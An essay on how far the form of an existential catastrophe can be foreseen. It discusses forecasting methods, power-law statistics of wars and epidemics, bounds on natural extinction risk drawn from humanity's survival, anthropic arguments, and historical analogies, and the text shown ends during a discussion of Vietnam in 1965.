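# How far the form of an existential catastrophe can be foreseen, and how to prepare

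## What it would mean to foresee how a catastrophe happens

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. None has ever happened, so we can't count past cases to estimate how often they occur or examine them to learn how they start, as an insurer can with warehouse fires. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that we can't establish a relative frequency of human extinction because it has never happened. They quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that experiment could verify theories about the end of the world "not more than once".

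People who study these risks therefore rely on indirect evidence. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the odds that a bioweapon would cause extinction. With no historical record to draw on, they used a survey of experts, earlier risk assessments and toy models, and they call the results initial guesses. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, an analysis of the risk of nuclear war, justifies its starting probabilities by citing three near misses: the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Petrov Incident of 1983 (a Soviet false alarm) and the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 in the same year.

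The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives three reasons for the difficulty: some events are extremely rare, some developments have no precedent, and some scenarios involve several interacting risks. The interactions are arguably the worst problem for anyone who wants to know how a catastrophe would unfold as well as how likely it is. A forecaster who doesn't know how risks interact can give a wider range of probabilities, but has to assume particular interactions to describe a course of events.

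### The basic terms

The definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction because some outcomes that leave people alive look about as bad. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) mentions a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. All of these depend on permanence, which makes forecasts of them harder to confirm than forecasts of extinction. If the test is how much value the future in fact loses, Greaves points out, someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might yet fall.

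A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover. The threshold is a matter of convention. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of 10% or more of humanity as an anchoring point, while Bostrom and Ćirković, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, propose 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 17 million to 100 million people, or roughly 1–5% of the world's population, so it meets the Bostrom and Ćirković threshold but falls well short of 10%.

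A hazard is something that can directly start a catastrophe, such as a pathogen or a war. A society's vulnerability determines how much damage a given hazard does to it. Arnscheidt and colleagues object that early research often treated risk as much the same thing as hazard, and so neglected how the world would respond. Amplification occurs when a society's own reactions and connections make the harm larger than the initial damage. ÓhÉigeartaigh takes an example from the astronomer Martin Rees, in which a disaster disrupts power and food supply chains and so quickly makes cities uninhabitable, presumably including cities that the disaster did not directly damage.

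The pathway is the chain of causes from first trigger to final outcome, and it is not obvious how far back to start it. Greaves imagines someone who helps a stranger across the road and, by accidentally changing who is later born, brings about a totalitarian takeover a century later. No method could foresee that. She considers a stricter reading of "bringing about", on which the causal chain has to be reasonably robust to small changes in the starting conditions. It seems sensible to apply the same limit to pathways and forecast only those that would still end in disaster if the details had gone slightly differently.

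### Five levels of prediction

A forecast about catastrophes can be right or wrong at five levels, roughly in order of detail:

1. how often they happen
2. how severe they are
3. which kind of hazard starts them
4. by what mechanism the hazard leads to the outcome
5. in what sequence the events follow one another, and when

Suppose that in 2045 a laboratory loses control of a virus that its staff have modified to spread more easily. The virus causes symptoms within days and kills perhaps a tenth of the people who catch it. But so many power, water and transport workers fall ill or stay at home that services fail across several continents. Famine follows, governments fall, and the survivors never rebuild. Suppose also that some forecasters in 2025 each got exactly one thing right about this catastrophe.

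One forecaster said that a worldwide disaster would probably strike within fifty years. This was correct, but it was compatible with anything from a bad pandemic to extinction. Another drew an accurate curve of how many people such disasters kill. Past events can inform both forecasts through base rates (how often events of a given kind have happened) and heavy tails (distributions in which rare, very large events account for much of the total harm). But such a curve may pool wars, famines and plagues, and the number of deaths doesn't show what caused them.

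Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the median expert surveyed at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave an engineered pandemic a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a natural pandemic 0.05%. The survey was informal and its respondents had no prior calibration, so the numbers deserve little weight. The fortyfold gap does suggest which kind of pandemic respondents thought more dangerous, but not how they expected it to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios for civilisational collapse from Gopal and colleagues. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more pandemic agents disrupt food, water, power and policing. In the "stealth" scenario, an agent with a long incubation time spreads to most of humanity before it causes symptoms. Gopal and colleagues think that both would most likely begin with the release of a human-modified agent. If the wildfire scenario occurred, a forecaster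 who had expected the stealth one would have named the right hazard but might have spent years developing tests for silent infections instead of ways to keep the water running.

Finally, even someone who correctly described the mechanism, including the role of essential workers, could not have named the laboratory or the year, or said whether water would fail before power. The *Global Systemic Stresses Report* (2025) from the Cascade Institute, a research centre that studies interacting global crises, makes a similar distinction. It separates stresses, which build up over long periods and which analysts can track and model, from trigger events, which are largely random in time and place. An analyst in 2025 might well have noticed how thinly staffed the power grid was, but could not have predicted the accident itself.

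A forecast can also fail at one level and succeed at a more detailed one. Astronomers have calculated the trajectories of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact of that size in the coming century. For an asteroid with a known orbit, astronomers can determine the kind of hazard and the date of any collision years ahead. Severity is harder to foresee, since it remains substantially uncertain whether an impact would bring down civilisation.

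Other schemes divide the subject differently. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, classifies risks by scope (how many people are affected), intensity (how badly each of them fares) and probability. These dimensions cover how often and how severe, but none of the later levels. *The existential risk space of climate change* comes closer to the five levels. It describes a threat by its mechanism, the systems affected, magnitude, probability, timing and speed, and scale. It leaves out the kind of hazard, presumably because it considers only climate change.

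### What existing estimates measure

Most published numbers belong to the "how often" level, and their quality varies widely. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 quantified claims across 13 kinds of hazard. They compared ten methods, including a couple that nobody had yet applied to existential risk. They judged each method on whether it makes good use of scarce evidence (rigour), can express how unsure its answer is and help to overcome bias (uncertainty), is feasible for a small research group (accessibility), and produces results that help with policy and communication (utility).

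| Method | What the analyst does | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general facts, such as humanity's position in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Projects from past events, or multiplies the chances of a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
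| Bayesian networks | Does the same, but allows for dependencies and updates on new evidence | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Reworks an existing climate, epidemic or asteroid model | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | States a personal judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Combines many people's judgements, usually by taking the median | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
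| Weighted aggregation | Gives some people's judgements more weight, for example those with better records | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Trains experts, or lets them revise their estimates after discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Lets people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal, and Beard and colleagues had less confidence in several of the "medium" ones. They find no best method. Each is rated low or very low on at least one criterion, and the three strongest overall (Bayesian networks, adapted models and enhanced solicitation) are all hard for a small group to use. They conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose and the available resources, though they would like to see much more structured work with experts. They are more critical of how researchers work in practice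 than of the methods. Of the 66 sources in their review, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These include every source on artificial intelligence. They also find that researchers still repeat weak estimates after better ones have appeared.

The table rates how well each method produces a probability, not how well it identifies a pathway. People can agree on a pathway and still disagree widely about its probability. The survey gives an example from the dispute over gain-of-function research on influenza, meaning experiments that give a virus new properties, such as easier transmission. Lipsitch and Inglesby on one side and Fouchier on the other used the same toy model, in which a pandemic requires a laboratory-acquired infection and then a failure of biosecurity, but their estimates of the probability differed by a factor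 of more than ten million. They disagreed partly about how to read old laboratory records, which Fouchier thought had to be adjusted for improving safety standards.

In a model like that, the analyst supplies the pathway. Respondents to an opinion survey may give a percentage with no particular course of events in mind. So a credible probability is weak evidence that anyone knows how the catastrophe would happen.

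### Severity and the use of the numbers

Seth Baum of GCRI (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied to the survey. (GCRI is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group.) Beard and colleagues had set severity aside in order to concentrate on probability. Baum argues that this separation does not hold, because an existential catastrophe is by definition an event that exceeds some minimum severity. In symbols:

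*P*(existential catastrophe) = *P*₁ × *P*₂, where *P*₂ = *P*(*S* ≥ *S*ₜ)

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the initial event occurs, *S* is the severity of what follows, and *S*ₜ is the threshold, which some authors place at the collapse of civilisation and others at extinction. Suppose everyone agreed that a major engineered pandemic had a 10% chance of occurring this century. The existential risk would be 1% if one such pandemic in ten would cross the threshold, but 0.01% if only one in a thousand would. People who gave these two estimates would disagree only about what happens after the outbreak, including how well the survivors cope.

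This seems right, and it matters for the five levels because estimating *P*₂ requires some view of vulnerability and amplification. Even a bare probability of existential catastrophe therefore includes an unstated guess about mechanism. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the coming century, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary, consider extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely. We can't tell from these estimates alone whether they disagree about how often such pandemics would start or about what would happen once they did.

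Baum also notices that methods rated as producing better results tend to be rated as harder to use. In a further reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accept the trade-off but maintain that the field could easily improve on both counts.

Baum would also often leave a risk unquantified. Quantifying a risk arguably matters only when it affects a decision, and an action that reduces a risk with no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers often care less about the number than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it. Rowe and Beard had earlier made the compatible point that different purposes need different kinds of estimate. Predicting a catastrophe, such as for insurance, requires an accurate probability. Setting priorities may require only a ranking of risks by likelihood, and coordinating different groups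 can be done with a rough bound that everyone accepts.

Preparations likewise differ in how specific a forecast they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs two kinds of analysis for this reason. Mapping a causal pathway identifies measures specific to that pathway, while describing a risk by its general attributes identifies measures that apply more broadly. Stockpiling a vaccine for the 2045 virus would have required guessing the right family of viruses years in advance. Storing food and installing backup water pumps would have required only expecting that services might fail, though these measures would have done nothing to stop the infection.

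## What records of past wars, epidemics and famines can predict

No recorded disaster was existential, but some were enormous, and these provide the most direct evidence about how often enormous disasters happen. The simplest way to use them is to calculate a base rate, by dividing the number of past events above a certain size by the number of years covered, and assume that the future will resemble the past. The forecaster also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as comparable with the one in question. This is difficult for engineered viruses and nuclear war, which have no past cases close to the relevant scale.

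### A count of past catastrophes

One count combines Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. It contains 85 catastrophes: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. Eleven of those have happened since 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill 10%, a rough fit to the data gives 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance in the next 25 years.

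These figures are uncertain because the record probably misses many early catastrophes. Catastrophes of every kind seem to become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which better technology should have made rarer. Most likely, people recorded more of them. The record also contains fewer catastrophes after about 1950. Famines have plausibly declined because of better food production and storage, which should last. Wars may have declined because of American dominance, so they could become more frequent again if that dominance ends.

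Wars, epidemics and famines also overlap. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China, appears twice in the count, once as a war and once as a famine. The leading theory of the Black Death is that a changing climate in Asia spread the disease by driving rodents out of the mountains, while a colder climate in Europe caused famines that left people too weak to resist it. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) notes that historians include famine deaths in the toll for the siege of Jerusalem but count only direct military victims for some other wars.

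All seventeen severe events were famines, wars or epidemics, but this does little to narrow down the mechanism of the next one. A society collapsing for any reason would probably suffer from hunger, violence and disease together.

### Heavy tails

The average size of past wars is a poor guide to the size of the next one because war sizes have a heavy tail, unlike adult heights, where the average is a good guide to the height of any particular adult. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights had the same average as now but followed a power law, the heavy-tailed distribution that fits wars. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured them in random order could go a long time without meeting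 anyone tall.

In symbols, a power law for wars is:

Pr(*x*) ∝ 1/*x*ᵅ, for *x* ≥ *x*ₘᵢₙ

Here *x* is the number of battle deaths, *α* determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger, and *x*ₘᵢₙ is the size above which the formula holds. Lewis Fry Richardson proposed this law in the 1940s. Clauset tested it on a standard dataset of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and found that it fits wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with an *α* of about 1.53. The frequency of wars of *at least* a given size falls with an exponent of *α* − 1, or about 0.53. Wars above a threshold ten times as high are therefore only about 3.4 times rarer (10 to the power 0.53).

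If *α* is below 2 and the power law continues for ever, the average size of a war is infinite. In practice, the average of the recorded wars never settles, because sooner or later a war is large enough to shift it. Cirillo and Taleb found the same problem in 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, but they note that the true average can't be infinite, since no war can kill more people than exist.

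Their solution is to stretch the scale:

*φ*(*Y*) = *L* − *H* log[(*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)]

*Y* is the number of deaths (rescaled to today's population), *L* is the size of the smallest conflict that counts, and *H* is the world's population, which was 7.2 billion when Cirillo and Taleb wrote. The transformation barely changes the death tolls of ordinary wars. If *L* is small enough to ignore, a toll of 72 million becomes 72.4 million, a toll of 3.6 billion becomes about 5 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. Cirillo and Taleb fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the transformed data, which have no upper limit, and then convert the result back into real deaths. The resulting average is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. The record understates the danger because it is too short to contain the largest wars that the process could produce.

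Death tolls from early wars are uncertain. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be a tenth of that. They therefore repeated the analysis with each toll drawn at random from between the lowest and highest estimates, and again with some of the conflicts left out. The shape of the tail barely changed, and they say their results would hold even if a third of the data were missing. This seems plausible because the method depends on orders of magnitude. They also think it unlikely that historians of Europe, Asia or Africa have overlooked a war that killed a million people, so the missing conflicts should mostly be smaller ones.

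### Whether war has declined

A base rate is useful only if the process that produces the events hasn't changed, an assumption known as stationarity. In Richardson's model, which makes this assumption explicitly, wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a fixed power law. The obvious objection is the "long peace" since 1945, during which no war has come close to the size of the Second World War. The psychologist Steven Pinker brought this to wide attention in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he argued that violence has been declining for centuries.

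Clauset tested the objection by simulating many histories, keeping the dates on which the 95 wars began and drawing each war's size at random from the historical sizes. A "large" war was one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The historical record has 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, about one every six years, but only 5 from 1940 to 2003, about one every thirteen. This drop could be due to chance, because 62% of the simulated histories had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, even though the simulated process never changed. Periods comparable to the violent years from 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars, were rarer, appearing in about 11% of the simulations.

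If the process is constant, there is a 43% chance that the next hundred years will include a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had about 16.6 million. Clauset also calculated that the long peace would have to last about another hundred years, or a few decades less if there were no large wars at all, before it became convincing evidence that the process had changed. Researchers can score a forecast of next year's conflicts within a year or so, but nobody now alive is likely to see whether this hundred-year forecast was right.

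Cirillo and Taleb likewise find no trend over the last 500 years. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, Cirillo says that large wars come so far apart that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

Other statisticians disagree. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, analysed 95 interstate wars from the same source as Clauset's. They looked for the date at which a change in the sizes of wars would best explain the data, and used the whole range of sizes instead of concentrating on the extreme tail. They do find evidence of a change for the better, most likely in 1950. The date is uncertain, however. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that the change could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. An earlier analysis by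 members of the same team, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, had put it at 1965. (PRIO is the Peace Research Institute Oslo.)

*After the Hemoclysm*, a working paper that uses a different database of conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, reports that new wars began far less often after 1950. The same is true of the larger half of the wars alone. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) detects changes as early as the first half of the nineteenth century. If this is right, the process was not stationary even before the long peace.

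These results conflict less than they seem to. Clauset tested whether a lull like the present one would be surprising if nothing had changed, and found that it wouldn't be. But with only 95 wars and a heavy tail, his test would miss many real changes, as he acknowledges, so he concludes only that any change can't have been dramatic. It seems fairly likely that something did change around the middle of the twentieth century. But this is weak reassurance about existential risk, which depends on the most extreme wars, for which there are hardly any data. Typical wars could have become smaller without a nuclear war becoming any less likely.

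Part of the dispute is over whether to adjust war deaths for population. Pinker divides the deaths in each war by the number of people alive at the time, which makes old wars look worse. Clauset objects that this assumes a war in Yemen would become proportionally more violent if Canada's population doubled. This is a good objection if the aim is to understand what produces wars. But a global catastrophe is usually defined by the share of humanity that dies, and for that purpose dividing by population is correct. A war that killed 20 million people in 1850 came closer to causing extinction than one that killed 20 million today would.

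A constant worldwide rate of war can also hide a lot of local variation. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts involving the same two states, including disputes that stopped short of war. Between about 250 days and 55 years, these gaps also follow a power law. This implies that two states are most likely to clash again soon after a conflict, and less likely the longer peace lasts. A forecaster could use this to identify which pairs of states are most likely to clash again.

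Clauset calls it a "profound mystery" that the statistics look so stable when population, technology and the number of states have all changed so much. He suggests that peace among the European powers may have happened to coincide with more conflict in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, in which case the steady rate is a coincidence and could end when either trend does. He also raises the possibility that more fundamental mechanisms keep the rate steady. Records of when wars began and how many people died can't show which explanation is right, although the two have very different implications for what would cause the next world war.

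### Epidemics

The best statistics on epidemics allow the rate to vary over time. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a list of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and effective treatments ended many of them, and they wanted to know how diseases behave without medical intervention. For the 182 listed epidemics with adequate records, they calculated intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population.

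Intensity also has a heavy tail, with an exponent of 0.71, so epidemics at least ten times as intense are about five times rarer. The same curve fits plague, influenza and the other diseases in the dataset over three and a half centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore keep the distribution of intensities fixed and let the number of outbreaks change. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur on average once every 91 years at the rate around 1918, but once every 400 years at today's rate. A conventional model with a constant rate gives 235 years for both periods. If diseases began to emerge three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider consistent with recent trends, the 400-year interval would fall to 127 years.

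They also estimate a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime of 100 years. The 38% is for a pandemic eight times as deadly as COVID-19 was, which is how deadly they think it might have been without lockdowns, contact tracing and other interventions. An epidemic as intense as the one observed would recur every 59 years on average. By the same formula, someone who lived to 100 would have about an 82% chance of experiencing one.

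Like the forecasts for wars, these predict only how often epidemics occur and how severe they are. The curve fits many different diseases because it doesn't depend on how they spread and kill. Marani and colleagues note that the statistics give no information about where an epidemic might emerge, and they leave open whether standard models of contagion can explain the shape of the tail. A health ministry could use the result to decide how much to spend on hospitals, but not whether to prepare for influenza or a new disease.

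### Extending the curve to extinction

Since the record contains no extinctions, the only way to get a probability of extinction from these curves is to extend them. Let *r* be the share of humanity killed. In the Wikipedia count, the frequency of catastrophes falls roughly as 1/*r* once *r* is above 1%, so events that are ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. Suppose instead that the frequency fell as 1/*r* to the power 1.5. Starting from 2% a year at *r* = 1%, the two curves give:

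| Share of humanity killed | Frequency falls as 1/*r* | Frequency falls as 1/*r* to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 2% a year | 2% a year |
| 10% or more | 0.2% a year | 0.06% a year |
| 100% | 0.02% a year | 0.002% a year |

In the last row, *r* has grown by a factor of 100. The first curve divides the frequency by 100 and the second divides it by 1,000 (100 to the power 1.5), so the chances of extinction over a century are about 2% and 0.2%. It would be very hard to tell which curve is right from five centuries of patchy records, because at *r* = 10% the first predicts an event every 500 years and the second predicts one every 1,600 years.

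Even if someone proved that the risk was exactly 0.02% a year, we wouldn't know whether all of it came from engineered viruses or all of it from nuclear war. The curve pools famines, wars and epidemics, and the calculation uses only the number of people each one killed. Splitting the data by cause wouldn't help much, since it would leave five severe wars and four severe epidemics. The shape of the curve doesn't identify a mechanism either. Clauset observes that power laws also describe earthquakes, forest fires, floods, riots and terrorist attacks, which have little in common.

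The first of several reasons to doubt that the curve continues so far is that extinction lies well beyond the data. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of humanity. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives a more extreme example. Researchers had fitted a power law to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending it to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extension covers another seven, so a very slight downward bend in the fitted line would make the probability at least 1,000 times smaller. The slope also varied widely over the period that the data cover.

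The Wikipedia count departs from its curve at the lower end. If the frequency fell as 1/*r* throughout, events that kill 0.1% of humanity would happen at a rate of 20% a year, but the observed rate is 8%. Missing records could explain the difference. The true curve could instead bend throughout, which would make extinction much less likely than 0.02% a year.

The last survivors may also be much harder to kill than the first victims. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A war that destroys every large city might kill half of humanity and then run out of targets. A curve fitted to smaller disasters contains no information about remote islands, submarines or food stores. (For the other kinds of existential catastrophe, such as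 a permanent collapse of civilisation, it isn't even clear what value of *r* to use.)

Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale doesn't solve this problem. It places the death of everyone at infinity, so any curve on that scale gives extinction a probability of zero, whatever the data. This is harmless for estimating the average size of a war, which was their purpose. Extending Clauset's curve for wars without an upper limit on deaths gives an annual chance of about 0.02% that a war will cause 8 billion battle deaths. This matches the first column of the table only by coincidence, since there will never be 8 billion soldiers to die in battle.

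These considerations mostly suggest that the extended curves are too high, but new hazards could make them too low. Death tolls from wars before 1945 don't reflect the effects of nuclear weapons. If new weapons make the worst wars much worse, a curve based mainly on old wars will be too low for the largest wars, which matter most here. The extrapolation could probably be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

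### Humanity's survival so far

There is one historical fact that bears directly on extinction, which is that it hasn't happened. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this to limit the risk from all natural causes together. If the annual risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is:

*P*(*T* ≥ *t*) = *e*^(−*μt*)

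where *T* is the total lifespan of the species. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk was almost certainly lower. If it had been 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk was probably lower than that too. Older starting points give tighter limits:

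| Length of the track record | Risk almost certainly below | Risk probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 a year | 1 in 137,000 a year |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 a year | 1 in 870,000 a year |

This method has the great advantage of requiring no list of hazards, so it covers natural dangers that no one has thought of as well as asteroids and supervolcanoes. For the same reason, it is the clearest example of a forecast that covers how often a catastrophe happens but not how. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found the result consistent with other evidence, including the rates at which other mammals have died out. Large volcanic eruptions were an exception that needed explaining. By one estimate, those that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres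 of material happen every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the loosest limit allows for all causes of extinction combined. But humans survived a very large one about 74,000 years ago, so most such eruptions presumably don't wipe out the species.

The extended curves look worse by this standard. If our ancestors had faced a risk of 0.02% (1 in 5,000) a year for 200,000 years, their chance of surviving would have been about 4 in a billion billion. The steeper curve gives a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, which would have left them a chance of about 2%. So either the curves bend downward before they reach extinction, or the risks they measure are much greater now than for most of prehistory. The second is possible, because people who lived in small, scattered bands couldn't have had a world war. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extend their epidemic curve and estimate that a pandemic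 that killed most of the world's population would now recur in less than 12,000 years on average. That would imply more than sixteen such pandemics in 200,000 years if conditions had always been like today's, which they haven't been.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical frequencies systematically underestimate the kinds of catastrophe that destroy observers. If some natural process sterilised most of a million planets like Earth, the scientists on the few that escaped would all find a peaceful geological history, and might conclude that they were safe. It might therefore seem wrong to conclude anything from our own survival, because nobody could have observed anything else.

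Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that the worry makes little difference. They added a second random process to their model to represent how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached this stage would nearly all have reached it unusually fast, so their histories would be short, but ours is long. In the simplest version, the correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop. The limits fail only if science almost always needs close to 200,000 years to develop. The researchers consider this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

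Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that there is no bias to correct. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack, this is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found ten living centenarians anyway. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Thomas thinks our own position need not resemble the first case, because nobody searched the universe for a surviving planet and then put us on it. Our survival this long is itself evidence that fatal events are rare.

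Thomas applies this to eruptions that each have some chance of ending life. If life has survived many of them, the true rate of eruptions was probably higher than the observed one, since histories with fewer eruptions were more likely to last. But the survival of life is also evidence that the rate was low. He argues that these effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good estimate. His argument relies on the standard view that we should judge by the evidence we have, even if we couldn't easily have had any other.

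Earth's survival for about 4 billion years can't by itself show that planet-sterilising events are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoids this selection problem by using the date Earth formed. If sterilising events were common, few regions of space would stay unharmed for long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with estimates of how many habitable planets formed at each time, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that sterilising events strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years.

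This limit is far tighter than the one from human survival, but it covers far fewer kinds of event. It applies only to events that permanently sterilise or destroy a planet and have nothing to do with human activity, so it excludes a natural plague that killed every human but left other species alive.

### Natural and human-made hazards

Humanity's survival so far limits the chance that natural causes will end it in a given century to less than about 0.7% by the loosest estimate and about 0.01% by the tightest. We have no comparably low limit for hazards that our ancestors never faced. We can repeat the calculation for the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, but at the same modest level of confidence, it rules out only annual risks above about 3%. A 3% annual risk would make extinction about 95% likely within a century, so surviving these 80 years rules out only extremely high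 risks.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless think that human-made risks are probably greater. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would still have been more than four times their loosest limit for natural causes. This is more an illustration than an estimate, because Kennedy's odds were an impression and the one in a thousand is an assumption. The argument makes natural extinction look unlikely, but it doesn't help identify which human-made hazard should worry us most.

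Occasionally the natural record can show that a human-made risk is small. Some people feared that particle accelerators might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom cite a report that cosmic rays cause similar collisions at least 1,000 times as often as the experiments do, and they infer that the annual risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. This works because similar collisions have already happened naturally many times. There is no such natural record for nuclear arsenals or for viruses that people have deliberately modified.

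Other hazards are partly natural and partly human-made. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and that modern travel could spread a disease that would once have remained local. Humanity's survival record can still be used to check estimates of these risks. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be, and perhaps 870 times. They would then have to explain what in modern life made the difference.

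## What historical analogies can predict

The curves in the last section use little more than the dates and death tolls of past disasters, while an analogy can also use anything else we know about them. For example, someone who compares a future pandemic with the 1918 influenza can ask how the disease travelled, which workers fell ill and what governments tried. Analogies therefore seem better for finding out how a catastrophe would happen.

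Falkenhainer (1990) describes analogical reasoning as finding similarities between two situations and using them to suggest that knowledge about one may also apply to the other. The difficulty is deciding which similarities are relevant to a given conclusion. In Falkenhainer's example, an icicle resembles a knife because both are hard and pointed. This is a good reason to think that an icicle could stab someone, but not that it could be kept in a kitchen drawer, where it would melt.

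A forecaster who uses an analogy chooses one or more past cases, matches their features to the present situation, and applies something from them to the present, such as an outcome, a frequency or a mechanism. The likely errors depend on whether the forecaster relies on a single precedent, counts outcomes across a reference class, or compares many past societies to find a common cause.

### A single precedent: Vietnam in 1965

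In late June 1965, President Lyndon Johnson was close to deciding to raise the number of American troops in Vietnam from 70,000 to more than 200,000. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war (Famous Trials, *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*), American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for more than four months, American troops were starting major ground combat, and Under Secretary of State George Ball had just sent his colleagues a memo warning of the danger.

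Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that three analogies can account for what the United States did next:

- **Munich.** In 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and they were at war with him a year later. The lesson was to stop aggressors early.
- **Korea.** American troops had kept the communist North from conquering the South, so intervention could work. But China had entered that war, so it was dangerous to threaten the North's survival.
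- **Dien Bien Phu.** France lost this battle in May 1954 and then gave up its war in Vietnam. The lesson was that a Western army could lose there again.

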